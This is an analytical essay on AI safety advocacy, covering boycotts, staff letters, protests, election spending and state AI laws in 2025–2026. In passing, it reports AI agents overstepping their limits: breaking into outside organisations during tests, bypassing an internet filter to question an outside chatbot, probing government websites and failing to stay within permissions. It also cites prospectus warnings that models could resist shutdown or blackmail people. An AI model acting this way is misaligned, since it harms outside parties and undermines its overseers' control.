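The demands that are cheap and easy to check don't make a model safe. If an evaluator finds a serious danger, the company can still release the model. By contrast, a company that made a cage-free pledge was at least promising to do what campaigners wanted.

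### Which conditions hold

A handful of companies train the most capable models, so campaigners have only a few to target, and some have famous brands. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to Fox 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Anthropic depends more on business customers, but it also needs the public's goodwill, because people who like its chatbot, Claude, ask for it at work. Its prospectus for selling shares to the public calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

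A bigger problem is that AI developers can less easily afford to give in. A supermarket that gives up caged eggs still has thousands of other things to sell, but an AI developer that gives up more capable models loses most of what its investors are paying for. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's prospectus makes AI that helps build better AI the core of its business plan, and claims that the company will lose to its rivals without it.

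The obvious secondary targets also profit from AI's growth. Two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and both have AI businesses of their own. Amazon and Google sell Anthropic computing power and each own more than $100 billion of its shares. Aramark had no comparable stake in caged hens. Universities, hospitals and banks would be easier to persuade, but no single one buys enough to matter much.

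Insurers may be the most promising target for such campaigns. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers who fear such a loss have their own reasons to demand outside audits before they cover a developer.

A powerful customer can also push for less safety. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has kept fighting the case, so it can tolerate losing an important customer when it chooses to.

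American developers copy one another's safety promises, as they did with outside evaluators in September. Campaigners in London or San Francisco have much less influence over a Chinese developer that has few Western subscribers and lets anyone download its models. This is a serious problem for a campaign demanding a pause, because a company that agreed would fear losing its place to one that no campaigner can reach. It hardly matters when the demand is for outside evaluation, which barely slows the company that accepts it.

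### Protests, watchdogs and hunger strikes

PauseAI, which advocates halting the most advanced AI development, ran a campaign in 2025 similar to the cage-free ones. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google and other companies had promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and on outsiders' role in testing them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish the model's first safety document until about three weeks later, and it included little on outside testing.

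PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June, and in August 60 British parliamentarians signed its open letter. The letter asked Google to do three things that are easy to check: count any public access to a model as deployment, commit to a timetable for safety reports, and name the outsiders who tested its models.

Google maintained that it was keeping its promises. In November 2025 it released Gemini 3 Pro with a fuller safety report that was close to what the campaigners wanted. The campaigners may have helped, but new laws in Europe and California also required developers to publish more about safety.

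Watchdog groups have had similarly unclear results. The Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' promises, pointed out in May 2025 that xAI had missed its own deadline for a finished safety policy. xAI published one in August. In February 2026 the group accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement covered only models that could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

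The commenter's objection about vagueness applies well to that dispute. But a California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so the state can enforce a promise that a company once made voluntarily. A campaign that gets one precise sentence into a framework could achieve more than one that gets the same sentence into a press release, though the company can rewrite the framework later.

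In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi began another strike outside Google DeepMind in London. He asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing more capable models if the other leading companies did too. Reichstadter continued for about a month, and neither company agreed.

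Hassabis came close to meeting Trazzi's demand in January 2026, when he told an interviewer at Davos that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. He gave up nothing by saying so, since nobody was offering such a deal. The statement could still help a government that wanted to negotiate one.

### The ChatGPT boycott

A group of mostly young, left-leaning activists launched the QuitGPT campaign in late January 2026. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, they objected to the $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife donated to Trump's political fund. They also objected to the immigration agency's use of a ChatGPT-powered tool to screen job applicants. By mid-February, about 17,000 people had signed up.

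The boycott grew much larger after OpenAI replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon in a deal worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). On 28 February, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before (Ekpotu, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*). Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States that same day (Axios, 2026, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*).

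OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted within days that the company had rushed the deal, and OpenAI added wording to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. Some of OpenAI's own staff had also objected, so the response can't be attributed to the boycott alone.

QuitGPT soon claimed 2.5 million participants, but this included people who had only shared news of the boycott. Suppose every one of them had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription:

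2.5 million × $20 × 12 = $600 million a year

That is about 3% of the $20 billion in annualised revenue OpenAI had reached in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. The real loss must have been much smaller, because most people use ChatGPT for free. The boycott was still going in June, when *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described it, but by August OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion. A company growing that fast can replace a few million lost customers before the loss shows in its accounts.

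The concession therefore probably came from embarrassment, as Brayden King's research on earlier boycotts would predict. The concession was also unrelated to the risk of losing control of AI. Many people who left ChatGPT switched to Claude, so their money went to another frontier developer. A boycott like this can reward the company that behaves better, but it doesn't slow the industry.

### Pressure from staff

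Employees can hurt an AI company more than the same number of customers can. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has about 5,300 employees and more than $6.6 million of yearly revenue per employee. Its rivals would happily hire many of them. Employees also know about unreleased models that outside campaigners usually don't know about.

Such a campaign won quickly at Google in 2018. That spring, thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. By June Google had said it wouldn't renew the contract, and it promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

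Staff don't always push towards caution, though. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back. They influenced the company much more than the safety advocate on its board did.

In July 2026, AI company employees addressed the speed of development in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,100 signatories at launch, and the companies endorsed it. Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for outside evaluators, coordination between companies, and cooperation between countries.

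The endorsements meant less than they seemed to. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus, the company will accept evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. That may be reasonable for a company that doubts its rivals would follow, but if every company takes this position, they can all support pacing and none of them will slow down. The letter gave the companies a shared aim, but they still need a government or a contract to make each of them act.

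An employee who resigns can get more attention than one who signs a public statement. The Anthropic researcher who resigned in September helped start the Senate talks on a safety bill. But resignations stop being news after the first few, and the movement loses whatever influence those employees had inside the company.

### Who caused the pauses of August and September?

| Date in 2026 | What the company did | Most direct cause |
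|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models | The Hugging Face break-in |
| To 28 August | OpenAI held back its largest planned training run of this kind | The break-in, and fears about its next model's hacking abilities |
| By 31 August | Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training exercises for several weeks | Its models' break-ins at real organisations during tests |
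| 12 September | Anthropic promised to take in outside evaluators, and OpenAI soon matched it | Unclear: incidents, staff and politics all contributed |
| By 25 September | OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Another agent that got round its restrictions |
| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failures in internal safety tests |

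Judging by the timing, the incidents are the best explanation for the August pauses. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* links OpenAI's first pause to the break-in, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the end date of the longer one. Anthropic announced its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a month after disclosing that its models had breached three organisations. Neither company was responding to a campaigner's demand. A developer whose agents are attacking outside organisations also has good legal and commercial reasons to pause.

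News agencies link the September pause to different incidents. The Press Trust of India traced it to 20 September, when an agent bypassed a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected it to earlier cases in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

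Meta also said in September that it had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Mark Zuckerberg used the delay to argue against the campaigners' larger aim, suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together.

No regulator ordered any of these pauses, but regulators may have had some influence on them. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*. A company that expects to be investigated would want to look careful.

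Campaigners and staff can most plausibly claim credit for the evaluator pledge. It came two months after the employees' letter and just after the researcher's resignation, and advocates had asked for independent audits since at least 2023. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and the Senate was discussing rules that would have been harder to avoid. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these influenced the pledge. The advocates had at least made outside evaluation a familiar idea by the time the companies wanted something to promise.

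METR's study of Anthropic gives some idea of what outside access can achieve. METR could examine unreleased models, but Anthropic kept much of the evidence from the public. The speed-up METR found suggests that Anthropic's summer precautions didn't slow it much.

### The pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic had made a much stronger promise, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It removed that promise in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

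Anthropic dropped the promise after twenty-nine months, before it became expensive to keep. This is a bad sign for voluntary commitments, since Anthropic's founders care more about these risks than most executives do and had written the promise themselves. Food companies, by contrast, tended to postpone their cage-free pledges only when the deadlines were near. Anthropic can reply that it changed its policy openly, and that a pause by one company might let a less careful one take the lead. It could have made the same argument about pausing in 2023, but by 2026 its competitors were closer and much more money was at stake.

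Three days after the new policy took effect, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract because it wouldn't loosen its restrictions on military use. So within one week, the company abandoned a promise that could have made it fall behind its rivals, but kept another even though that meant losing a contract. Two decisions by one company can't prove a rule, but campaigners might expect developers to accept demands that cost money more readily than demands that would let a rival overtake them.

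The August pauses complicate the comparison. Anthropic stopped some risky training six months after weakening its pledge, and OpenAI held back a major training run. Companies may pause without a promise when they can see an immediate danger. Campaigners wanted the promise to cover dangers that are serious but have not yet caused public embarrassment.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had filed a confidential draft prospectus. It published the full document on 26 October and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after selling $81.3 billion of shares. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June.

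When a company goes public, campaigners can normally buy shares, propose resolutions and try to win over large investors. At Anthropic they could buy shares and propose resolutions, but they couldn't win a vote against the founders. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) explains that the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to protect the company's mission, elects four of the seven directors. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concludes that public shareholders will have no say in how the company is run.

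This arrangement also protects the founders from investors who want faster growth. Outside shareholders couldn't vote out the seven founders for accepting a costly safety demand. What the founders and staff think should therefore matter more to campaigners than what pension funds think. Employees who pledge shares to charity also get votes on certain matters. Mowshowitz says that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he regards as a good governance body but not a safety body.

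The listing gives those same employees more reason to want growth. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that they could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, but most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell the bulk of their holdings. An employee with most of their savings in Anthropic shares may hesitate to sign a letter that could lower the share price.

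Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when it took in $17 billion. Only $70 billion falls due within the next year, and Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments even before it sold the shares. It could afford a pause of several months, but a pause of several years would leave it paying for data centres it had little use for.

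The dangers of AI don't seem to deter investors much. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes warnings that the company's models could resist being shut down, blackmail people, or improve too quickly for anyone to test them properly. The shares cost $83 in the offering and opened at $111.50, about a third higher. A protest outside the company's office is unlikely to put buyers off if a written warning of human extinction doesn't.

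The disclosure rules may be more useful to campaigners. A listed company has to publish regular accounts and tell investors about events that could affect the share price, and shareholders can sue it for misleading them. A false claim about safety testing could therefore lead to a lawsuit as well as damage the company's reputation. Companies will probably promise less as a result. Anthropic's prospectus refers 42 times to the company's purpose of developing advanced AI for humanity's benefit, but it also includes the sentence "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

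## Can a mass movement be built in a few years, and should it be?

Campaigns against nuclear weapons and climate change each grew from one person's initiative to more than a million protesters in roughly two years or less. AI safety's largest marches in 2026 drew only a few hundred people, even though most American voters that year thought AI would do more harm than good. A popular movement still seems worth attempting, but it will probably grow faster through unions and other groups that already have members than by recruiting marchers one at a time.

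### The case for going public

Working quietly with officials no longer produces much. Transformer credits insiders with helping bring about Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's testing institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. Trump has since revoked the order, and the EU has moved to weaken and delay its act.

The defeat of SB 1047 in California persuaded some advocates that modest requests don't work either. The bill covered only very large or expensive models and mainly required safety plans, yearly outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, but AI companies still fought it. These advocates argue that if such a mild bill provokes that much opposition, they may as well ask for what they really want and gather enough public support to get it. But California passed a milder law, SB 53, a year later, so modest requests sometimes succeed.

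Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with groups that have their own power. McCoy argues that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever groups have organised by then will shape the law.

Supporters also think the public already agrees with them. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's latest survey of the British public, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. Protesters also need hardly any training, so anyone worried about AI can join a march right away, whereas the conservative legal movement took decades to turn students into judges.

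In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, listed what such a movement would need: a shared grievance, an event that brings it to a head, leaders who can tell a good story, money, and politicians who are open to change. The article found that people were still more infatuated with AI than afraid of it, and that AI had not yet had an event like the Chernobyl disaster, which mobilised opponents of nuclear power.

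Both have changed somewhat since then. Voters have turned against AI, and OpenAI's agents have broken into another company, though this was far less serious than Chernobyl. Money for organising is still short. In *AI in on the march*, a longer report from the same group, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) estimate that civic safety initiatives receive less than 0.1% of global AI funding. They also describe the existing groups as small, concentrated in rich countries, and divided between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction.

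### Leicht's case against

Leicht thinks trying to build a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. Few people will march over loss of control, so organisers would have to attract people who care more about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. Those people could then take over the movement, especially since the demands that would make AI safer keep changing and a large group can't easily keep up. Politicians could satisfy its members with a law that does nothing about catastrophic risk.

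There were signs of this at the London march of February 2026, which PauseAI organised with a new group called Pull the Plug. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, protesters often brought up data centres and water use, and a group of picture-book authors and illustrators had come because AI companies were copying their work. One speaker talked about Apple's app store and hardly mentioned AI.

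Leicht's next objection is that a funded movement would make genuine public support look fake. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to drop a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. Leicht thinks they did so because the opposition, voiced by Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn among others, seemed to reflect what ordinary conservatives felt. Politicians don't much need the votes of 5,000 protesters, but they may take the protest as a sign of what many other voters think. If officials learn that AI safety donors paid to recruit the protesters, they may start to dismiss unprompted complaints as well.

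Radical groups could also damage the experts' reputation, because most people know so little about AI safety that they will judge the whole field by its most visible members. Transformer reports that the Center for AI Safety hired a video producer, John Sherman, to run its public engagement and parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to "burn them down", meaning the AI companies' labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want AI shut down.

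In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack, but many strangers on social media cheered it.

Leicht recommends separate organisations that each represent a particular group on a particular issue, instead of a broad movement. The model is Encode, which presents itself as a voice for young people and has made progress by working on laws against AI-generated child abuse material. Unions could do the same for workers, and artists could do so on copyright. Opponents would find it harder to blame such groups for what AI safety campaigners do, and each group would have a demand that its members understand.

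### Replies to Leicht

McCoy calls Leicht's attitude "anti-politics". Others object that a few experts have no right to decide who may organise around a danger that everyone faces. Neither reply addresses the possibility that a legitimate movement could still get a useless law passed.

A more useful reply is that campaigners lose little by raising extinction alongside other issues. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, every demographic group ranked it last among their concerns about AI. If lawmakers will ignore extinction anyway, campaigners may do better to start with jobs or children and then lead people to the larger danger, as Sherman now recommends.

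Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to halt data centre construction, raised in the discussion of *contra leicht on ai pauses*, a reply to a later post by Leicht, is a counterexample to capture. The halt is the sort of popular demand that Leicht expects to crowd out concern about catastrophe, but the bill would also ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws protecting humanity from existential risks. That clause is easy to bargain away, but it shows that a popular bill can also address existential risk, even though the concern is unpopular.

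Leicht and McCoy would work with many of the same unions and parents' groups, but they differ on whether AI safety should lead the coalition openly. Leicht's version is safer if there is plenty of time, because each group can build its own reputation. It is slower to produce a demand about the most advanced AI, since none of these groups exists to make one.

### How fast other movements grew

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze is probably the closest precedent, because its demand also required a rival country's cooperation. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side checking that the other complied. About a million people rallied for disarmament in New York in June 1982. That November, voters approved a freeze in eight of the nine states where it was on the ballot,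 and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution in favour.

The campaign never achieved a freeze. The resolution was not binding, the House voted later the same month to fund a new missile, and the Senate rejected the freeze in the autumn. Around 70% of the public supported the freeze in polls, but Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states in 1984 against an opponent who favoured it. Reagan did sign a treaty in 1987 that abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles, though historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves.

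The school climate strikes grew even faster. Seven months after Greta Thunberg began hers alone, more than a million pupils went on strike, and the marches of September 2019 came six months later. In Britain, Extinction Rebellion was also blocking streets in London. Parliament declared a climate emergency in May 2019 and the next month passed a target of net-zero emissions by 2050. The government's expert advisers had been working on that target since the previous autumn, so the protesters were pushing for something officials were nearly ready to do.

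Both movements built on earlier organizing. The freeze spread through churches and peace groups that had existed for years, and Waging Nonviolence says decades of grassroots climate work came before Thunberg's protest. AI safety can reuse that work only if the older groups join in.

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, prefers the example of British abolitionism, which changed public opinion quickly. But the ban on the slave trade came twenty years after the main committee was founded in 1787. Transformer points out that this would be too slow for anyone who expects human-level AI soon.

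### What protest does to opinion and votes

Protests tend to happen where people already agree with them, so researchers need something random that affects turnout to measure a protest's effect. Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and Yanagizawa-Drott (2013) used rain to study the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending that held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Fewer people turned up where it rained, so the researchers compared rainy counties with dry ones that had been equally likely to get rain. The movement grew stronger afterwards in the dry counties, and Republicans did better there in the 2010 elections. The researchers estimated that each extra protester led to roughly seven to fourteen extra Republican votes.

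This is good evidence that a young movement can affect an election within nineteen months. But the effect depends on the movement's size. At fourteen votes per marcher, 400 marchers would add 5,600 votes. The Tea Party also had the support of a major party and a television network.

Disruptive protest is riskier. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments in which people learned about either moderate protests or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The extreme actions reduced support for the movement, whatever its cause.

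Radical tactics may still help other groups in the same movement. In two experiments with 2,772 people in total, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) described a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement alongside a more radical one. People supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect.

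A study of a real protest found something similar. Social Change Lab had YouGov survey 1,415 British people before and after Just Stop Oil, a radical climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The study had no comparison group that hadn't heard of the protests, so other news could explain part of this small change. Two of the researchers also wrote Social Change Lab's report calling for an AI movement.

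Violence can harm a movement much more. Omar Wasow (2020) studied black-led protests in the United States during the 1960s. Nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. The riots after Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, and Wasow thinks this shift probably decided that year's election.

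Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates when the public can tell them apart, but doubts the public could do so in AI safety, where the same donors might fund both. The experiments don't test this, because they presented the two groups as clearly separate. Policy organisations can reduce the danger by keeping their funding and staff separate from those of protest groups, and everyone has good reason to exclude people who talk about violence.

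### The marches of 2026

San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has had the most AI protests. Stop the AI Race, a group led by the former hunger striker Michaël Trazzi, held four between March and November. Estimates of attendance at the July march range from over 200, in Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, to about 400, in Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026).

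| Date | City | Organiser | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | London | PauseAI | A few dozen |
| February 2026 | London | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | About 300 at the peak |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200, by the organiser's count |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | 200 to 400 |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Dozens |
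| 20 October 2026 | San Francisco | Irreplaceable | About two dozen |
| 14 November 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About 150 |
| November 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | Hundreds |

The London protests have grown since 2025, but the San Francisco ones haven't grown since July. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports only dozens of marchers on 17 September, shortly after the Anthropic researcher's resignation. The lack of growth is discouraging because the Hugging Face break-in became public between the July and September protests.

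The November rally did spread more widely. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*, which includes AFP interviews, reports about 150 people in San Francisco, while HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race* reports about a hundred. Supporters also gathered in about twenty cities that day, with about a hundred people in Paris. They wanted Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence at their meeting in Shenzhen five days later. Public accounts of that meeting don't mention such a ban.

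A coalition can reach more places quickly. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions launched Irreplaceable in August 2026, and by 20 October it had organised walkouts in 50 American cities and campuses, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Only about two dozen people joined the San Francisco walkout, and one of their signs read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

Americans are still willing to protest about other things. No Kings, a movement against Trump that began in 2025, claimed at least eight million participants in March 2026, according to News.at's *Landesweite Anti-Trump-Proteste vor US-Kongresswahlen* (2026).

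### Agreeing is not the same as acting

In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of American voters said AI would harm society more than it would help, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports. But marching takes much more effort than answering a pollster. If the British survey's 72% applied to the country's roughly 55 million adults, about 40 million people would feel better about AI with more regulation. Pull the Plug counted 500 participants over the whole day in London, or about one in 80,000 of those 40 million.

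Voting falls somewhere between the two. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) says voters don't yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. Both can be true, because people can call any number of issues a major factor while ranking only a few near the top.

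Campaigners therefore need to know which messages make people act. The LessWrong essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* points to a randomised trial in which Social Change Lab measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different AI harms. Research by the same group, which Transformer saw before the trial's release, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Weapons may be a good issue for a coalition because they worry people who have never thought about superintelligence and raise the question of who controls AI.

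### What the election money bought

Two networks of political committees fought over AI policy in the November elections. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants lighter federal rules and spent at least $54 million.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
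|---|---|---|
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

The second network backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate doesn't mean its money worked better. The networks opposed each other in a Democratic primary in New York, where Public First spent $15 million to support Alex Bores, the author of the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost. In South Carolina, Leading the Future and a related committee spent $4.8 million backing a Republican senator, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The senator lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

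Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, interpret the results as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. Politicians may interpret them the same way, which matters in itself. But the results are weaker evidence about voters, because Democrats won almost everywhere. UA.News reports that several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost, while the Democrats it supported did better. This suggests that a candidate's party mattered more than their position on AI.

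Public First gained two useful allies in Congress, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado. But it isn't a popular movement. Anthropic provided half of the $80 million that Public First's main fundraising arm had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Opponents who want to call public concern about AI manufactured could use this funding as a strong example.

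In November, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Opponents of data centres have a local grievance and a demand that a city council can meet, and they have already won more votes than any march against superintelligence. These restrictions do little to prevent loss of control of AI, because companies can build in other cities. But the opposition has brought together many people who distrust AI companies, and campaigners who want a treaty or a pause could start by going to their meetings.

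## Which parts of patient movement-building still work on a short schedule?

Drafting laws, placing trained people in government and recruiting experienced professionals still work, because each can have an effect within about a year. Preparing students for research careers and saving money for later decades pay off mainly if timelines are long. The rest of the patient strategy can help on a short schedule if it relies on experts and contacts the movement already has.

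| Element | Lead time | Earliest useful effect | Value if transformative AI comes within 5 years | Value if it comes after 15 years | On a short schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft laws kept ready | Two months to two years | A state law | High | Medium, because drafts go out of date | Useful as it is |
| Placing trained people in government | About a year | Advice to an office working on a bill | High | High | Useful as it is |
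| Mid-career recruitment | Weeks to a year | An experienced manager or lobbyist in post | High | High | Useful as it is |
| Research institutes | Nine months for a report by established experts, five years or more for a new field | A report that lawmakers use | Medium | High | Useful if changed |
| Books and public argument | Weeks for an essay, about five years for a scholarly book | Attention from officials | Medium for essays, low for books | High | Useful if changed |
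| Relations across parties and countries | Months with existing contacts, years without | Support from a former opponent | Medium | High | Useful if changed |
| Student outreach | Three years or more | A first research job | Low | High | Useful mainly if timelines are long |
| Durable funding | Immediate if spent, decades if saved | Salaries in a year when donors lose interest | Low | High | Useful mainly if timelines are long |

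The ratings are rough judgements of leverage, so they don't account for how likely each timeline is. The evidence is strongest for the first three rows and student outreach.

### Three state laws in ten months

California needed two attempts to pass an AI safety law. Senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, safeguards before training began, and a way to shut a model down. Fines could have reached 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that 165 companies and organisations registered opposition. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

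Newsom then asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement. Its members included Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI scientist who had opposed SB 1047. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* says that the group's recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had just vetoed, except that they barely discussed legal liability.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was mainly about protecting whistleblowers when he introduced it in February 2025, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). The experts published their final report in June, and Wiener expanded the bill to follow it. Newsom signed it on 29 September, less than eight months after Wiener introduced it and a year after the veto.

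SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety plans, report serious incidents, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. It leaves out the earlier shutdown and pre-training rules. In the summer of 2025, lawmakers weakened the bill to satisfy opponents. They dropped independent audits, which an earlier version would have required from 2030, and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, September 2025). The full duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a fine for one violation would be less than 0.2% of their yearly revenue.

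Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. A developer that loses control of a model generally has to report the incident only if someone is hurt. Under that definition, OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, the kind of early accident regulators would want to know about. A separate rule covers models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

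New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025. The version legislators first passed banned releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The governor then negotiated amendments. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that an audit requirement disappeared during months of talks in which the industry had a lot of influence. The amended act closely resembles California's.

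Illinois was faster. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an AI safety bill on 3 February 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), but it stalled in committee. On 11 May she filed an amendment that replaced the entire text of SB 315, an unrelated bill about predatory loans, with an AI safety act. The Senate passed the amended bill ten days later, as Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315) including organisational requirement* (2026) records, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

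The bill became law eight weeks after the amendment. Illinois also required yearly outside audits, which California and New York had dropped. An idea that Newsom vetoed in September 2024 became law in another state twenty-two months later.

Illinois could move this quickly because its lawmakers borrowed a text that the industry already accepted. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists had urged lawmakers to create a common standard across states, and OpenAI endorsed the bill. The audits are also mild, because the auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety plan, and a company with a weak plan can pass. A ready draft can get a mild law passed within months, but it would help less with a law that could stop a training run, since companies would fight it harder.

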